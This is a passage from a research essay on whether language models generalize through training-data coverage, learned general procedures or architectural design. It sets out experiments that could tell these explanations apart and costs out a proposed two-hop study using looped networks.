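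Researchers can also alter a network's intermediate results. If the network follows a certain procedure, changing the result of one step should change the answer as the procedure implies. Kohli and colleagues' early networks failed this kind of test on 60-step chains. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because different procedures can respond to a change in the same way. For this reason, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* cautions that its interventions do not identify a unique algorithm.

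### Narrow rules under the same tests

A model that relies on many narrow rules could still pass these tests if it had the right rules. For example, each rule could deal only with remainders. Under one such rule, if two numbers leave remainders of 3 and 5 when divided by 7, their sum leaves a remainder of 1. There are 49 such rules for division by 7, 121 for division by 11 and 169 for division by 13, or 339 in total. No two numbers from 0 to 1,000 leave the same three remainders, so these rules are enough to add any two whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, which covers about 500,000 sums.

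A model that had learned these rules would be exact on all those sums, however different they were from its training examples, but would fail abruptly once the total passed 1,000. For example, it would answer 99 to 600 + 500, because 99 and 1,100 leave the same remainders. A pocket calculator also has a largest number it can handle. Changing one of the model's rules would have a predictable effect too. If someone altered the rule for remainders of 3 and 5, about one sum in 49 would be wrong.

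This model therefore passes every test within its range, although none of its rules can add two numbers. The narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models are less efficient. Some respond to remainders, but others respond only to answers in a certain range. A model that relied on ranges would need new rules for every new range of numbers, and training examples to learn them from. It could still get every three-digit sum right if it had enough rules.

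The better test is how quickly the amount a model must learn grows with the number of cases. A model that memorizes a 10 by 10 additive table needs all 100 cells, while one that adds row and column values needs 19. For a 100 by 100 table, the first needs 10,000 cells and the second needs 199.

### When the distinction changes a prediction

Mohamadi and colleagues compared this growth for modular addition. With *p* numbers there are p² possible questions. They proved that a kernel method needs to train on at least a fixed share of the questions if its K is chosen in advance and treats all the number symbols alike. Such a method starts out treating 5 as no more similar to 6 than to 40, and its measure of similarity stays the same throughout training. Two-layer networks with suitably limited parameters can change their measure of similarity, and they need only about p^(5/3) questions. Increasing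 *p* from 100 to 800 therefore multiplies the data requirement by 64 for the fixed kernel but by only about 32 for the network.

"Interpolation with a fixed measure of similarity" and "learning a procedure" are thus different hypotheses, with different predictions about how much data a model needs and whether it can learn that equivalence is transitive. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, networks behaved much like fixed kernels until they had fitted the training questions, and K changed greatly afterwards. A single network can therefore match the first description early in training and the second later.

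If the representation is free to change, the choice between calling something interpolation and calling it learning an algorithm is often only one of wording, as with the additive table. Another example is Olmo 3's improvement on murder mysteries after training on similar ones, which could reflect either coverage or a narrow procedure. Neither label gives us any further predictions until someone specifies which other problems the model should now be able to solve.

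The coverage and general-procedure explanations therefore conflict only if coverage is defined narrowly, as with Chang and colleagues' swaps. If coverage means that the training data determines the answer, a general procedure needs it too, and the remaining question is whether the model finds a representation that lets it work the answer out. Anyone who claims that a model only interpolates should specify the representation in which the test is close to the training data before seeing the test results, because otherwise the claim will fit any result.

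## Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing about a model or its training and hold the rest fixed. The predictions below are about the generalization gap, not out-of-distribution accuracy alone. Coverage here means only that the training data contains a test case or an equivalent one.

| Intervention | Coverage | General procedures | Design |
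|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same data | Little change | Gap shrinks | Little change |
| Wider coverage, same size | Gap shrinks for newly covered cases only | Gap shrinks for uncovered cases too | Little change |
| More layers, same number of parameters | Little change | Little change | Gap shrinks if depth is the limit |
| Repeated layers, same effective depth | Little change | Little change | Gap shrinks if separate layers are the limit |
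| Changed prediction direction | Gap shrinks only for facts trained in the missing direction | Gap shrinks for other facts too | Gap shrinks at every size |
| Invented facts instead of natural ones | Gap widens | Little change | Little change |
| Removal of semantic duplicates, then retraining | Gap widens | Little change | Little change |

### More parameters

Model size has an effect of its own only under the general-procedure explanation. Comparing released models isn't a proper test of this because the larger ones often differ in training length and recipe too, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out. Even in a controlled comparison, a larger model may overfit a small dataset. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a small image classifier did better out of distribution than one 5.5 times its size when training data was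 limited.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games that contain no checks, then tested how the models replied to a check. They paired positions so that, of the same two moves, one is legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model that doesn't take the position into account can't get both right. A model with 9.7 million parameters ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so in 78%, although it had trained on less data. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 93–97%.

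This result favours general procedures, though it rests on one run per model size. Coverage could also explain it, because players avoid exposing their king even in games without checks, and a larger model may learn more from these related examples. If size had made no difference, that would not have ruled out general procedures, because the models might have been too small or stopped training too soon.

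### Wider coverage

The coverage and general-procedure explanations both predict that more varied data will help, so the informative test cases are those that the added data still doesn't cover. Variety is usually confounded with quantity because the two increase together. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a series of training sets that grew from 0.26 to 1.55 million samples as new kinds of task were added.

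*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) fixes the total number of images and changes only how many combinations of colour and shape they show. More combinations helped, while more images of each did not. With 75% of the combinations in training, the model drew every missing one correctly. The model seems to have learned a general procedure, but coverage could also explain the result if swapping familiar parts counts as connecting the missing combinations to the others. To rule this out, researchers need to decide before the test which swaps count. They also need to check where each part appears, because Pruthi and colleagues found that the choice of training and test examples can change the results whatever the architecture.

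If wider coverage closes the gap, the design was not an absolute barrier. It may still have determined how much coverage the model needed.

### More layers

At a fixed number of parameters, very deep networks may perform worse overall because their layers are so narrow. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), ordinary transformers with 374 million and 778 million parameters predicted text best with 24 layers and did worse with 64. If a very deep network fails to close the generalization gap, this overall decline could be the reason. Comparing networks with equal in-distribution accuracy helps check for this.

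A smaller gap in the deeper network wouldn't prove that the shallow one had too few steps, because depth also affects which rule a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 small transformers, 66 of which followed a simple counting rule that always failed on the new inputs. Sixty-one of these had one layer, none had two and five had three. The number of attention heads, a measure of width, had no significant effect. Someone who favors the general-procedure explanation could say that depth only made the right rule easier to find.

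### Repeated layers

Only the design explanation clearly predicts different gaps for looped and ordinary networks of the same effective depth. The looped network normally has fewer parameters (31–61% as many in Schwethelm and colleagues' comparison), which makes its failure hard to interpret and its success more convincing.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can matter as much as the architecture. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow up to 15 links around a circle of 16 points. A looped network, which ran the same four layers eight times, solved the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer network solved it in none. At a lower learning rate, the looped network again succeeded in all five runs, and the ordinary one succeeded in four. Researchers therefore need to rule out poor tuning before concluding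 that an architecture can't learn a task.

However, the two networks solved the task differently. In the looped network, the intermediate points became readable step by step, but in the ordinary one they all became readable between layers 26 and 30. On a circle of 32 points, the ordinary network did not get past the first link in any of three runs, while the looped network followed six links in one run and at most one in the others.

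### Changed prediction direction

Training a model to predict facts backwards changes the training method but also supplies the missing direction of each fact, so an improvement on those facts supports both the design and coverage explanations. Researchers could separate the coverage explanation from the general-procedure explanation by training the model on some facts in both directions and on others in only one, then testing the second group in the direction the model had not seen.

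The added text also gives the model more training on each fact, so a control model should get the same amount of extra text in the original direction. Backward prediction is not especially difficult in itself. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models can learn from fully reversed text about as well as from normal text.

If the one-way facts don't improve, someone who favors the general-procedures explanation could still attribute the failure to too few two-way examples or to names that span several tokens. Someone who favors the coverage explanation would have to account for any improvement by showing that the data contained the missing direction in some other form.

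### Invented facts

Ordinary text can't contain combinations of invented facts, because nobody has written about those facts. But models usually learn invented facts later and from fewer documents than natural facts, and the names in them are unfamiliar.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) suggests that unfamiliar names are not the main problem. Three large models, answering without written reasoning, combined up to three facts with at least 94% accuracy when the prompt stated the facts under invented names. They combined two facts with only 37–64% accuracy when they had to recall real ones, even though they knew each fact. Names did seem to matter when the models had to combine six facts. One model scored 29% and the other two scored at chance when the prompt used invented names, but the models scored 36–71% when it used real names, perhaps because they could also use their memory.

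A fair test would therefore add the invented facts during pretraining, as often and in as many wordings as the natural ones. If the gap still widened, supporters of the general-procedures explanation could argue that the model had stored the invented facts less firmly. Supporters of the coverage explanation could account for a gap that didn't widen by pointing out that relations such as "born in" were still familiar.

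### Removing duplicates and retraining

The most direct test of coverage is to delete every training item equivalent to a test item and train the model again. Spiesberger and colleagues write that nobody has tried this with a true hold-out. The closest attempt, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), removed text that shared 13-token strings with a benchmark and retrained a model with 1.34 billion parameters. Removing only exact matches leaves reworded duplicates in the training data.

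Deleting data can also harm a model in general, so the experiment needs controls. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model that rates captions. The first was trained without duplicates of test items, the second without random items, and the third without items matched to the duplicates. After three passes through the data, the first model's agreement with human ratings on the duplicated test items was 28.9, compared with 36.2 for the second and 35.9 for the third. All three scored between 57.0 and 57.2 on the other test items, so the first model's loss came from removing the duplicates.

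Researchers also have to decide how similar an item must be to count as a duplicate. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, removing all drawings and paintings hurt performance far more than removing only the closest matches. Coverage could still explain the gap if a narrow removal has no effect, because equivalent items may remain, and general procedures could still explain it if a wide removal hurts performance, because the removal may also have taken out the examples needed to learn the procedure.

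One of Marosi and Antal's controls helps with this problem. They let chess models read replies to check but didn't train them to predict those replies. They later trained some copies of the models on the real replies and others on a false rule made by scrambling the move labels. Models trained from scratch learned the two rules about equally fast, but the pretrained models needed 2.4 to 16 times more data for the false one. So the rest of their training had taught them something relevant to check, rather than only making them faster learners. Part of what they had learned came from related positions where the king was not in check.

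### Why a curve is not enough

Plotting the gap against model size may not be enough to show whether it is heading for zero. In this invented example, *x* is the number of parameters in hundreds of millions, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Parameters | Measured gap | 40 · x^−0.2 | 15 + 25 · x^−0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 200 million | 34.6 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
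| 400 million | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| 800 million | 26.6 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| 10 billion | not measured | 15.9 | 19.8 |
| 1 trillion | not measured | 6.3 | 15.9 |

Both curves pass within a quarter of a point of every measurement, but the first eventually falls to zero and the second levels off at 15 points. With 1,000 test questions of each kind, random error in the gap would be about 2 points, far more than the difference between the curves over the measured range.

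Real fits of training loss have the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found two curves that fitted a set of artificial results almost equally well but implied a 74.6-fold difference in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that estimates of the level at which loss stops falling varied widely between samples, even when each estimate used 128 training runs.

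Even a perfectly measured curve of the gap against scale wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The gap could fall to zero because larger models learned a procedure, or because the data also grew and covered more cases. It could level off because of the model's design, or because the data source never produces certain cases.

### When two causes work together

The explanations can also be true in combination. Coverage can decide whether a network learns a procedure, and architecture can decide how much coverage that takes. A two-by-two experiment can reveal such an interaction. Suppose that researchers train ordinary and looped networks on narrow and wide data and find these gaps, again in percentage points:

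| | Narrow coverage | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60 | 50 |
| Looped network | 55 | 10 |

Wider coverage alone reduces the gap by 10 points, and looping alone by 5. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would leave a gap of 45. The actual gap is 10, so

interaction = (55 − 10) − (60 − 50) = 35

These 35 points require both causes. Looping would get credit for 40 points if someone widened the coverage first, but only 5 if they introduced looping first.

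*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) uses the same calculation to test whether adding images to the training data increases a looped model's advantage over an ordinary 48-layer one. The researchers registered the test before seeing the final results. The deeper ordinary models lost less accuracy when images were added, but they started with lower accuracy and so may have had less to lose. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether this explains the difference or whether adding images hurts looped models in particular.

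Other studies have found both kinds of result. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copied test problems, which is an interaction between size and coverage. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), networks with 1, 4 and 10 layers all failed to recall facts in new contexts when the training contexts varied too little, although extra layers made learning faster.

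### What open models allow

Many companies publish a model's weights but not its training data, which rules out most of these tests. Several recent projects publish both, including Olmo 3 and *Apertus 1.5* (2026). *OPEN-1B* (2026) also lets anyone replay a single training step exactly. *Gaperon* (2025) describes models with up to 24 billion parameters whose pretraining data includes fictional facts intended for later research.

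The cost of retraining depends mostly on the model's size. Three pretraining runs of a 151-million-parameter model cost about $66, according to *ufakzeka-1* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per hour for each graphics processor (GPU).

Finding semantic duplicates adds to the cost of removing them. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about 384 GPU-hours to make 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and some smaller datasets searchable. Making all of the pretraining data searchable would take at most about 38,000 GPU-hours, or $77,000 at about $2 per GPU-hour, not including judging the matches or retraining the model.

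### An experiment that has not been done

None of these studies varies size, coverage and layer sharing together. An experiment on two-hop questions could do so by extending the design that Kohli and colleagues used. It would use three kinds of network, each in three sizes:

| Network | Parameters in the layers | Effective depth | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 120 million, 380 million, 1.2 billion | 24 | 1× |
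| 6 layers of the same width, run 4 times | 30 million, 95 million, 300 million | 24 | 1× |
| 6 layers twice as wide, run 4 times | 120 million, 380 million, 1.2 billion | 24 | 4× |

The looped networks of the same width use as much computation as the ordinary ones, and the wider looped networks have as many parameters. If both kinds of looped network outperform the ordinary ones, neither extra parameters nor extra computation can explain their advantage.

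Every network would train on 32 billion tokens. Three-quarters would be ordinary text, and the rest would describe 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. Each of the 40,000 facts would appear on its own, and 270,000 two-hop statements would each combine two facts. These statements would draw on 60% of the facts in the narrow condition, 95% in the wide condition and all of them in the complete condition. The main test would ask about pairs of facts from the 5% that both the narrow and wide conditions leave out of the two-hop statements. No condition would combine those pairs in training. The gap would be the difference between accuracy on these questions and accuracy on new combinations of facts that the two-hop statements did use.

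| Explanation | Expected accuracy on the main test, narrow and wide conditions |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Near chance in every network |
| General procedures | Rises with size, even in ordinary networks, and more with wide data |
| Design | Near chance in ordinary networks of every size, high in both kinds of looped network |
| Design and coverage together | High only in looped networks with wide data |

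All three explanations predict success in the complete condition, so failure there would mean the training had not worked. The narrow condition would also repeat each practised fact in more combinations, which might raise accuracy on familiar questions and so widen the gap for another reason. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies as well as the gap.

Five runs of each combination at each of two learning rates would make 270 runs. *LinMix* (2026) reports 233 GPU-hours for training a 1-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens. If GPU-hours grow in proportion to computation, the experiment would take about 71,000 of them, or roughly $143,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. With statements of about eight tokens, each network would train on every invented fact about 3,200 times. Kohli and colleagues' four-loop networks needed about 2,000 passes, so 3,200 should be enough, although mixing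 in ordinary text could slow learning.

Even if size had no effect in this experiment, larger models might behave differently. Allen-Zhu saw only the first signs of two-hop ability in 8-billion-parameter models and expects three-hop questions to need even larger runs.
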